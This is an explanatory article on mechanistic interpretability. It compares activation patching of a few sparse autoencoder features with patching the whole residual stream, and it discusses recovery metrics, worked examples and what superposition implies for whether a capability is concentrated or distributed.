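# Patching a few sparse autoencoder features versus the whole residual stream: is a capability concentrated or distributed?

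## Background: residual streams, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Researchers use it, among other things, to investigate whether a skill is located in a few identifiable places in a model or spread over much of its internal state.

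*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with prompts about landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The weights are the same in both runs and the prompts differ only in the landmark, so the difference in the answers must come from the numbers the model computes along the way. If a researcher copies some of those numbers from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and the answer changes to "Paris", then the copied numbers carried whatever the answer depended on. The researcher can copy a few numbers or the model's entire state at some stage, and how far each restores the "Paris" answer is evidence about how concentrated the capability is.

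### The residual stream, neurons and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-2-2B. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the process, with normalisation steps left out, essentially as

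h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + u_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and u_ℓ are the outputs of that layer's attention module and MLP. It follows that the stream at any layer equals the token's initial vector plus everything that the modules have added so far. Earlier layers have no other channel to later ones, which is why Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the stream as a bottleneck.

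An attention module consists of several heads. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream. Only attention can move information between tokens, so the model relies on it in the landmark prompt, where the name appears a few tokens before the model must answer.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Strictly, a neuron is one entry in the longer list. Pythia-70M, a very small open model often used in this literature, has a stream of 512 numbers and 2,048 neurons in each of its six MLPs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the term more broadly for any single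 coordinate of an internal vector, including those of the residual stream, so a comparison against "neurons" can mean different things in different papers.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

A vector of 2,304 numbers is a point in a 2,304-dimensional space. Moving along a direction in that space changes the coordinates in fixed proportions, raising some and lowering others. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along a direction v of length one, and adding a positive multiple of v moves the activation further that way. The model's output step uses such measurements. Apart from normalisation, the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" is proportional to how far the final stream vector extends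 along one particular direction. A model feature is a variable that the network itself represents and uses. The usual assumption is that each model feature is a direction, with one for the language of the text, say, and another for its sentiment.

The directions that represent features need not line up with single coordinates. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status, known as a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate its coordinate system and adjust the surrounding matrices to match without changing the computation. Even where the axes are privileged, single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that attention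 heads have the same problem and conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

### Sparse autoencoders

If model features are directions and the coordinate axes do not reveal them, researchers need some way of finding them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a widely used tool for this. It is a small separate network that researchers train on recorded activations from one place in the model, often the residual stream after a given layer. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, an SAE rewrites an activation x as

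x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

The v_i are directions of length one that form a dictionary, which is the same for every input. The coefficient f_i is the strength of entry i in this activation, and it is zero for almost all entries. The vector b is a constant offset. The right-hand side without ε is the reconstruction, x̂, and ε is the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation. The term "feature" can be confusing, because SAEs are trained to find directions that reconstruct activations with few active entries, and whether the model also uses them as variables has to be tested separately. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entries "latents" for this reason.

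The coefficients come from an encoder. In the standard design it multiplies the centred activation by a matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. The training loss, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers want few nonzero coefficients, but gradient-based training can't minimise their number directly because tiny adjustments don't change a count, so the sum is used instead. An SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate, so researchers hold the directions at length one. The penalty also pulls every coefficient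 towards zero, including those of features that are plainly present.

Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with a variant called TopK. The encoder computes all the coefficients, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Since K fixes the sparsity, the loss reduces to ‖x − x̂‖². This K is a property of the SAE and is different from k, the number of features later copied from one run to another, though papers often use the same letter for both. Lieberum and colleagues use another variant, JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero if it is below that feature's learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

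*ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for browsing SAE features, uses dictionaries of 16,384 entries for the 2,304-dimensional stream of Gemma-2-2B, or about seven entries per dimension. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about a million entries on the same model, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Few features are active at once in any of these dictionaries. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides residual-stream SAEs for the later Gemma 3 models, with sparsity settings of 10, 50, 100 or 150 active features per token. With 100 active features in a dictionary of 16,384, more than 99 per cent of the coefficients are zero at any one position. Two runs with 100 active features each may have largely different active sets, so the coefficients of up to 200 features can differ between them at a single position.

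### Patching, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure much as follows, here with the landmark prompts:

1. Choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), and a corrupted prompt, which differs in the respect under study ("The Colosseum is in").
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
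3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at a chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored clean one, and let the rest of the network compute from there.
5. Compare the output of this patched run with the other two.

Activation patching can target the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP or an attention head, a single neuron, or an SAE feature. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer units.

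To put a number on the result one needs a metric m, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Recovery is then

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If the metric were +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +2 after the patch, recovery (R) would be 6/8, or 0.75. R is 0 when the patch leaves the metric unchanged and 1 when it restores the clean result. R is not strictly a percentage, though. Barez and colleagues point out that it can exceed 1 or drop below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same, since the denominator is then close to zero. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, found negative recovery for one attention head, meaning that copying the head's clean output moved the model further from the clean answer.

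Recovery depends heavily on which layer and tokens are patched. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tested a model that had to favour the correct description over its rivals, and corrupted the input by swapping the names. Copying the clean residual stream at the name tokens gave a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12, 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and zero by layer 24. Patching the name, description and marker tokens together recovered at least 0.86 at every layer, while patching the description tokens alone recovered almost nothing at any layer. Most likely, the model had already moved the relevant information out of the name positions by the later layers. Patching only the name tokens at layer 24 would therefore have wrongly suggested that the names were irrelevant.

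The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that deal with which leader it is, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. The two prompts can also pose the same question. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) uses the same grade-school maths problem in both runs, but adds three worked examples with step-by-step solutions before it in one of them.

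Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda tested both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Under noise, the effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one under word swaps, which hardly stood out. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never otherwise enters, and they recommend word swaps. Factual recall looked much more sharply localised under noise than under word swaps, so the choice of corruption can affect whether a capability appears concentrated.

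### Sufficient or necessary

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the copied part is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Ablation tests whether a part is *necessary* by destroying it in a normal run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Zero-ablation replaces the part's activations with zeros. Mean-ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset, which keeps them at a typical value but removes their dependence on the input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Gao and colleagues observe that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a very poor substitute for the stream scores well when zero-ablation is the baseline. A third way to test necessity is to copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which removes only the information that distinguishes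 the two prompts.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run and copying corrupted activations into a clean run can give opposite results. Suppose a component C fires only if A and B both carry the right value. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the behaviour. A patch can therefore contain something necessary even if it recovers none of the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, copying in either a clean A or a clean B restores the behaviour, and corrupting just one of them in the clean run does no harm.

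High recovery can also be misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Patching in that neuron's clean value fully restores the behaviour, even though the head and both word vectors are also necessary, because the clean value already includes their effects. Full recovery from a single neuron late in the network therefore shows that the result passes through the neuron, but not that the neuron computes it.

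Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly. Their test keeps the chosen components as they are and holds everything else at reference values. In an ordinary patch, later parts of the network can still change in response to the copied activations, and those changes may produce much of the effect.

### What counts as a capability

In these experiments, "capability" nearly always means performance on one narrow task. Barez and colleagues write that researchers who study circuits, the subnetworks that carry out a behaviour, define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. A standard example is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Other common tasks are making a verb agree with its subject, deciding which of two numbers is greater and recalling a fact about a landmark.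 A finding that one of these capabilities is concentrated in a few places does not automatically extend to broader ones such as "reasoning" or "knowledge of geography".

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the metric. The usual choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Zhang and Nanda favour it, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. It registers small partial effects and is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer and so look like an improvement. The log-probability of the right answer avoids this problem, but it stops rising once the model is nearly certain. Probability distorts effects more, because it depends exponentially on the logits. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage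 point or by forty, depending on its starting value.

Accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right, is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a capability, but it is also the most misleading measure for judging whether a capability is concentrated or distributed. If ten components contribute equally to the right answer, patching any one of them may leave accuracy unchanged. If nine are already in place, adding the tenth takes the model over the threshold for answering correctly, so the tenth seems responsible for the whole capability. The same evenly distributed mechanism can therefore look absent in one experiment and concentrated in a single component in another.

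## Patching a few features and patching the whole residual stream

Take one layer and one token position, and call the activation there x_clean in the clean run and x_corr in the corrupted run. The same SAE decomposes both, so subtracting one from the other removes the constant offset b and leaves

x_clean − x_corr = Σ Δf_i v_i + Δε

Here Δf_i is the clean value of SAE feature i minus its corrupted value, and Δε is the same difference for the reconstruction error. A full-residual patch replaces x_corr with x_clean, which adds the entire right-hand side. A surgical patch sets only k chosen features to their clean values, so it adds only k terms of the sum. Whatever the surgical patch fails to transfer must therefore come from the other features, the error term, or the way these combine with the chosen ones.

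Most terms of the sum are zero, because few features are active in either run. Some papers define k as the number of dictionary entries and patch each one at every token, while others, including the one by Marks and colleagues, count a feature at each position as a separate unit.

The equation holds for any dictionary, even one made of random directions, because ε is defined as whatever the features miss. Being able to break down a difference between two runs into SAE features is therefore not evidence that the network uses those features.

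### Two versions of the surgical patch

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, add the feature differences to the untouched activation:

x′ = x_corr + Σ_{i in S} Δf_i v_i

where S is the set of chosen features. They used indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, with pairs of sentences that differed in one name, such as "Bob" and "Vanessa". They copied features at every token position of one layer, enlarged S one feature at a time, and measured how far the model's predictions still were from those for the other sentence. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The result is a patch curve, a plot of the effect of a patch against the number of features in it. At layer 11, a small number of SAE features brought the predictions closer to the target than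 the same number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

However, the curves did not reach zero, because the patched activation still lacks Δε even when S contains every feature. Dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues had trained with a stronger sparsity penalty reconstructed activations less well, so their curves levelled off at a higher divergence.

In the other version, the researcher takes k feature values from the clean run and the rest from the corrupted run, decodes them with the SAE, and replaces the activation with the output. The output contains only the features' contributions and the offset, so it equals x′ − ε_corr. Because it omits the corrupted run's reconstruction error, the activation changes even when k is zero.

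That change can be large. *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, a 2024 post about GPT-2 small, compares replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction and replacing it with a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. A researcher who uses the decoder should therefore start the patch curve from the decoded corrupted run with no features copied. Otherwise the curve mixes the effect of the features with the effect of inserting the SAE.

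### A worked example

Suppose the metric is a linear readout, m = w·x plus a constant, where w is a fixed vector. Each feature then contributes Δf_i (w·v_i), the error contributes w·Δε, and these contributions sum exactly to the change in m. For example, suppose m differs by 10 between the clean and corrupted runs. Three SAE features contribute 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8, forty others contribute 0.1 each, and the error term contributes 2.0.

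| What the patch copies | Change in the metric | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature | 2.0 | 20% |
| Top 3 features | 4.0 | 40% |
| Top 13 features | 5.0 | 50% |
| Top 23 features | 6.0 | 60% |
| All 43 features | 8.0 | 80% |
| All 43 features and the error (full-residual patch) | 10.0 | 100% |

The patch curve rises steeply to 40 per cent with the top three features, then by one percentage point for each of the forty small features, and stops at 80 per cent. The remaining 20 points come from the error term, which could contain one strong model feature that the dictionary lacks or hundreds of weak ones. A researcher who measured only the top three features and the full stream would see 40 per cent against 100 and might conclude that most of the capability is distributed. The small features support that conclusion for at most 40 of the missing 60 points.

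Even the forty small contributions are ambiguous. Suppose the network has a single model feature along a direction u, and its change between the two runs contributes 4.0 to the effect. A large dictionary may represent this feature with forty narrower entries, which researchers call feature splitting. If all forty point almost exactly along u and are active together, each may contribute a fortieth of the effect, or 0.1. The patch curve is then the same as it would be for forty independent model features, although the network uses one direction.

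Splitting can also produce this curve through averaging. Suppose each of the forty entries is active only for landmarks in one country. On any one prompt, a single entry contributes the full 4.0. Over a set of prompts divided equally among the forty countries, each entry contributes 0.1 on average, so the averaged curve again has a long, shallow tail. This arrangement is probably more common, since SAE training favours having few entries active at once. Researchers can easily detect it by choosing the features separately for each prompt, because four features are then enough to reach 80 per cent.

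The choice between the two versions of the surgical patch matters here too. Suppose the error contributes −1.5 to the metric in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the clean run, which gives the same difference of 2.0. Decoding removes the −1.5, so the metric rises by 1.5 before the researcher copies any features. The top three features then seem to recover 55 per cent and all 43 features 95 per cent. If the error contributes +1.0 and +3.0 instead, the same two patches seem to recover 30 and 70 per cent. Subtracting the effect of decoding alone brings the figures back to 40 and 80 per cent in both cases.

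All the contributions in the table are positive, but some may be negative in a real model. If a gap of 10 consisted of terms that add 13 and terms that subtract 3, copying only the positive ones would give a recovery of 130 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general version of this for patches that divide an activation into orthogonal parts. As long as the rest of the network responds roughly linearly, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. Recovery near 100 per cent from a few features does not establish that the other features are irrelevant, because their effects may cancel each other.

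### Why a full patch recovers everything

Researchers judge the patch of a few features against the full-residual patch, which they count as 100 per cent, but that score is often guaranteed. Since later layers read only the residual stream, replacing it at every position gives them the same input as in the clean run, so they compute the same output. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such a site a complete cut. The two prompts must have the same length and matching positions, but the result doesn't otherwise depend on the task or the model. Even a network with random weights would score 100 per cent at every layer, provided that its outputs for the two prompts differed before patching.

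Patching the whole residual stream at the earliest layers does almost the same thing as replacing the prompt. At the end of the network, it copies the finished answer. After the last layer of a model that predicts the next token, patching only the final position is enough to copy the answer, because the logits depend only on the vector there.

Patching only some positions is more informative than patching a whole layer because it can fail. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare two versions of a movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, patching either word at layer 2 moved the output about half as far as patching the whole layer, so information about the sentiment was divided between the two positions at that layer.

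A patch of a few SAE features should be scored against a patch of the entire residual stream vector at the same position. Suppose ten features at one position recover 40 per cent, and the entire vector there recovers 50. The features then transfer four fifths of what the vector does. Comparing them with the 100 per cent recovered by patching all positions would make them look much weaker, because that figure includes contributions from other positions.

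In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that takes a set of labelled table rows together with an unlabelled one and predicts the missing label. In one dataset the label was y = a·b + c, and they corrupted b. They then replaced the full residual stream after each of the 18 layers in turn and recovered about 100 per cent every time, which they describe as "consistent with a highly distributed representation". But this patch replaces everything that the earlier layers pass to the later ones, so the result would have been the same if one number had carried the answer through the entire network.

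Their finer patches are a better test, and for this dataset they suggest the opposite. The model's input for a row consists of four blocks, one each for a, b, c and the label. Gupta and colleagues copied the clean output of an attention module for one block at a time. In layers 0 to 4, patching block b recovered more than 100 per cent, block a about 55 per cent, and block c almost nothing. Patching the label block recovered almost nothing in the early layers but about 100 per cent at layer 17, the last layer. The relevant information seems to have started in b and moved to the label. When the table contained only one row to predict, patching that row's label token recovered everything, and patching any of the other 264 tokens had a negligible effect at most.

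In their second dataset, the label was the square of the sum of fifty features, and patching any single block recovered little at any layer. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the need to combine all fifty features. They may be right, but the design of the experiment could also explain the result. They had shifted ten features at once, so no single input block contained the whole corruption. They also replaced only the output of one attention module, which left the corrupted contributions of earlier layers in the stream. By their account, the model's prediction comes from the label block. If so, copying the whole residual stream at that block after the last layer would have to recover everything here too.

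*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar patch, that the mechanism is concentrated. Here the prompt suggests a wrong answer, and the activations come from a different model instead of a different prompt. The researchers copied a residual-stream activation at layer 26 from a model with consistency training into the base model. On prompts where the trained model was right and the base model accepted the suggestion, this recovered 78 per cent of the gain in accuracy.

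Full recovery is not guaranteed here, because the later layers of the two models can have different weights. The 78 per cent recovery is therefore evidence that the base model's later layers can use what the trained model has computed by layer 26. But "concentrated" here means that one layer is enough, while Gupta and colleagues call a representation distributed because each layer is enough on its own. Both experiments copied whole vectors, so neither can show whether the effect depends on few or many directions within them.

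### Locating a computation by layer and token

Whole-vector patches are much more useful for finding out when information moves from one token to another. *Deneb-Vritra* provides a detailed example with Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions by scoring each option. Every option consists of a marker token, a short name and a description, and the score comes from the marker. As described earlier, the researchers corrupted the input by swapping the names between options, and copying back the clean name tokens worked well only up to about layer 15. The markers show the reverse pattern:

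| Tokens patched | Layer 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Most of the handover happens between layers 15 and 16. On two other question types, held out for testing, recovery from patching the markers rose from 0.14 at layer 15 to 0.70 at layer 16. Patching the question or text tokens restored almost nothing at any layer.

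A separate experiment confirmed the route by stopping each marker from attending to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17. The model then followed the misplaced name on 16.2 per cent of questions, down from 66.9 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at about 90 per cent. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options in those layers made little difference.

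The route was concentrated in a few layers and tokens but distributed across many attention heads. Disabling any one head reduced the name-following rate by at most 8.8 percentage points. The ten most influential heads accounted for 29 per cent of the summed effect of all heads, and the top twenty for 44 per cent.

These patches don't show how many directions within the marker vector carry the choice. We could use a surgical patch to test this, and the layer results suggest that layer 16 is a good place to apply it because the information has just arrived there. By layer 24 the marker vector probably contains a nearly finished score, and finding a feature that transfers that score would reveal little about how the model chose.

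### Comparisons that make a gap informative

A single pair of results, such as 40 per cent recovery from patching three features and 100 per cent from patching the full stream, is consistent with too many explanations. The whole patch curve alone rules some of them out. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend judging a set of components by both its size and how much performance it recovers. They consider recovering 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components more impressive than recovering 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

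The curve also depends on how the researcher ranks the features. *From Correlation to Cause* includes two curves for the same SAE on GPT-2 small. The ten features with the largest values on each input reproduced 84 per cent of the activation's variance, while the ten that best distinguished particular names reproduced only 21 per cent. These curves measure reconstruction, not recovery, but they illustrate how much two top-ten sets from the same dictionary can differ.

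The next comparison is with k random features. Drawing them from the entire dictionary makes the test too easy. If 200 of 16,384 features differ between the runs, fewer than 4 per cent of random sets of three contain one that differs, so almost any selected set would do better. It is fairer to draw only from features that changed, preferably by similar amounts. In the worked example, three features drawn at random from the 43 would recover 5.6 per cent on average, compared with 40 per cent for the top three.

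In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) applied the same principle to deletion. Removing the subspaces that made a variable readable reduced two pretrained models' relative accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension reduced it by less than 3 per cent. The dimensions have to match because deleting enough random directions also does damage. In Jiang's small models, this damage began at around 32 directions on a bracket-counting task.

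A partly random dictionary can also serve as a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEs whose directions or activation patterns are partly random, and finds that they match fully trained SAEs on interpretability. If such an SAE produced the same patch curve as the trained one, the curve would be poor evidence that training had found the model's own features.

Copying all SAE features without the error gives the ceiling for patching any selection of features from that dictionary. In the worked example, the ceiling is 80 per cent. If the top three features recovered 40 per cent and all features recovered only 45, most of the gap between the three-feature patch and the full residual-stream patch would come from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. If all features recovered 98 per cent, nearly all of the gap would come from features outside the top three. The ceiling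 can be low even when the error is small. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, the errors made up between 1 and 15 per cent of the activations' variance, yet removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

One can also copy the error alone, by adding Δε and leaving every feature at its corrupted value. In the linear example, this recovers the remaining 20 per cent. In a real network, the recoveries from the features alone and the error alone need not add up to 100 per cent, because later layers can respond to the two in combination. A substantial recovery from the error alone would mean that the SAE has missed something the network uses. This is plausible because the error is not just noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector.

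The last comparison is with a subspace of the same dimension as the set of features. In a form equivalent to the one in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the patched activation is

x̃ = x_corr + P(x_clean − x_corr)

where P projects onto a k-dimensional subspace. The subspace can be random, it can come from another method, or it can be the one that the k chosen feature directions span. This last choice differs from the surgical patch because it copies everything that lies along those directions, including whatever the SAE has assigned to other features or to the error. It can therefore expose one kind of splitting. If forty features all point nearly along u, projecting onto any one of them recovers almost the whole 4.0. If they are forty orthogonal features, it recovers 0.1.

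A better subspace may also close much of the gap without changing the model. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for locating variables inside language models, learned subspaces gave the best results, while choosing among SAE features worked no better than choosing among the ordinary coordinates of the vector. Researchers have to test such a subspace on new prompts, because for a single pair of runs the direction from x_corr to x_clean restores everything, which would make any capability look one-dimensional. Learned directions can also overshoot. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on the movie reviews, and it moved the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as the full patch at the same site. In their experiments, most of this kind of excess came from the training objective.

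## Superposition and the different meanings of "distributed"

"Distributed" has several meanings, and superposition concerns only one of them. So when a few SAE features recover 40 per cent of a capability and the whole residual stream recovers all of it, calling the capability "distributed" is ambiguous, and superposition may not explain the gap.

The word "distributed" comes from neuroscience, where its opposite is the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In a distributed representation, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) mentions that the neuron known for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

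### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they generated artificial ones. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

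h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each of these directions. The offset b is learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network represents the m most important features in orthogonal directions and leaves out the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it can represent more features when they are sparser. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented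 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

An example with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is on with probability p, independently of the other. The network could store only feature A and always output p for feature B, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Or it could store A as +1 and B as −1. If only one is on, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both are on, which happens with probability p², they cancel and the network misses both. The error is then 2, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 instead of 0.09.

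### The pentagon and interference

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. If all five have length one, the dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.81. The readouts before the offset and the ReLU are then as follows:

| Active features (value 1) | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
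|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With only feature 1 on, features 2 and 5 still read as 0.31, a false signal called interference. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative offset can remove the positive ones. An offset of −0.45, combined with directions about 20 per cent longer, gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four. However, a feature with a true value of 0.5 then reads as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads as 0. The trained networks learned a slight negative offset, a compromise between removing interference and preserving weak features.

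When features are not sparse enough, they are often active together and can interfere, as in the second row. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, so the strongest readout belongs to a feature that is off. The share of inputs with two or more of the five features active rises from 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity to 81 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity.

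Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including itself, onto that feature's direction. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5 of a dimension, so the five features together use exactly two dimensions.

Interference is much weaker in a space with thousands of dimensions. In general, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it, the readout of feature j is

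v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

where a_i is the activation of feature i and the sum is the interference. A mathematical bound that Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) use in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* limits how small the overlaps can be. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√m. For 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the exact bound is 0.019. If 100 other features are active with similar strengths and their overlaps are of this size with random signs, their combined interference is typically around 0.19 of one feature's activation.

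A layer can hold a very large number of features in superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from being able to read them out with a linear function, and proves that a layer can do both for a number of features exponential in its number of neurons. We can't infer from this capacity how many features a trained model actually has.

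### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls a capability distributed may mean any of three things:

- One model feature extends over many neurons. The direction for "in France", for example, has a nonzero component on most coordinates.
- One capability uses many model features. Naming a landmark's city might depend on separate features for its country, its language, its architecture and so on.
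- One capability extends over many layers or token positions. Gupta and colleagues used the word in this sense when patching any layer of TabPFN-2.5 recovered the answer.

Superposition implies only the claim about neurons, and not in every case. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of individual neurons in language models, points out that several features could share one neuron without using any other neurons. The pair stored as +1 and −1 above is an example.

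The number of features a capability depends on is separate from whether those features are in superposition. In the pentagon, suppose a later layer must answer "yes" exactly when feature 1 is on. Feature 1 overlaps with four others, but the task depends only on feature 1, so setting it to its clean value restores the answer. Conversely, a network without superposition could give every feature its own neuron and still add up a hundred features to reach a decision.

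The table below shows calculations for four cases, all assuming a 2,304-dimensional stream, a linear readout and a perfect dictionary. The capability depends either on one feature or equally on a hundred. In the superposed cases, the feature directions are random.

| How features are stored | Features the capability uses | Recovery from the ten best neurons | Recovery from up to ten relevant SAE features |
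|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| One neuron each | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| In superposition | 1 | about 4% | 100% |
| In superposition | 100 | about 4% | about 10% |

"Neurons" here means coordinates of the stream. A full-residual patch recovers 100 per cent in every row. The gap between the SAE features and the full patch depends on how many features the capability uses and hardly at all on whether they are in superposition, so a large gap neither follows from superposition nor confirms it. Even the failure of single neurons is weak evidence of superposition, because 2,304 orthogonal features would also give about 4 per cent without superposition if they were rotated away from the coordinate axes.

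### What superposition predicts for patching

If a model stores its features in superposition, patching single neurons should work badly, because each neuron carries a small part of many features. Patching features from a good dictionary should work much better if the capability depends on only a few of them. Superposition is therefore a reason to expect that patching a few features will work on narrow tasks, and low recovery needs further explanation.

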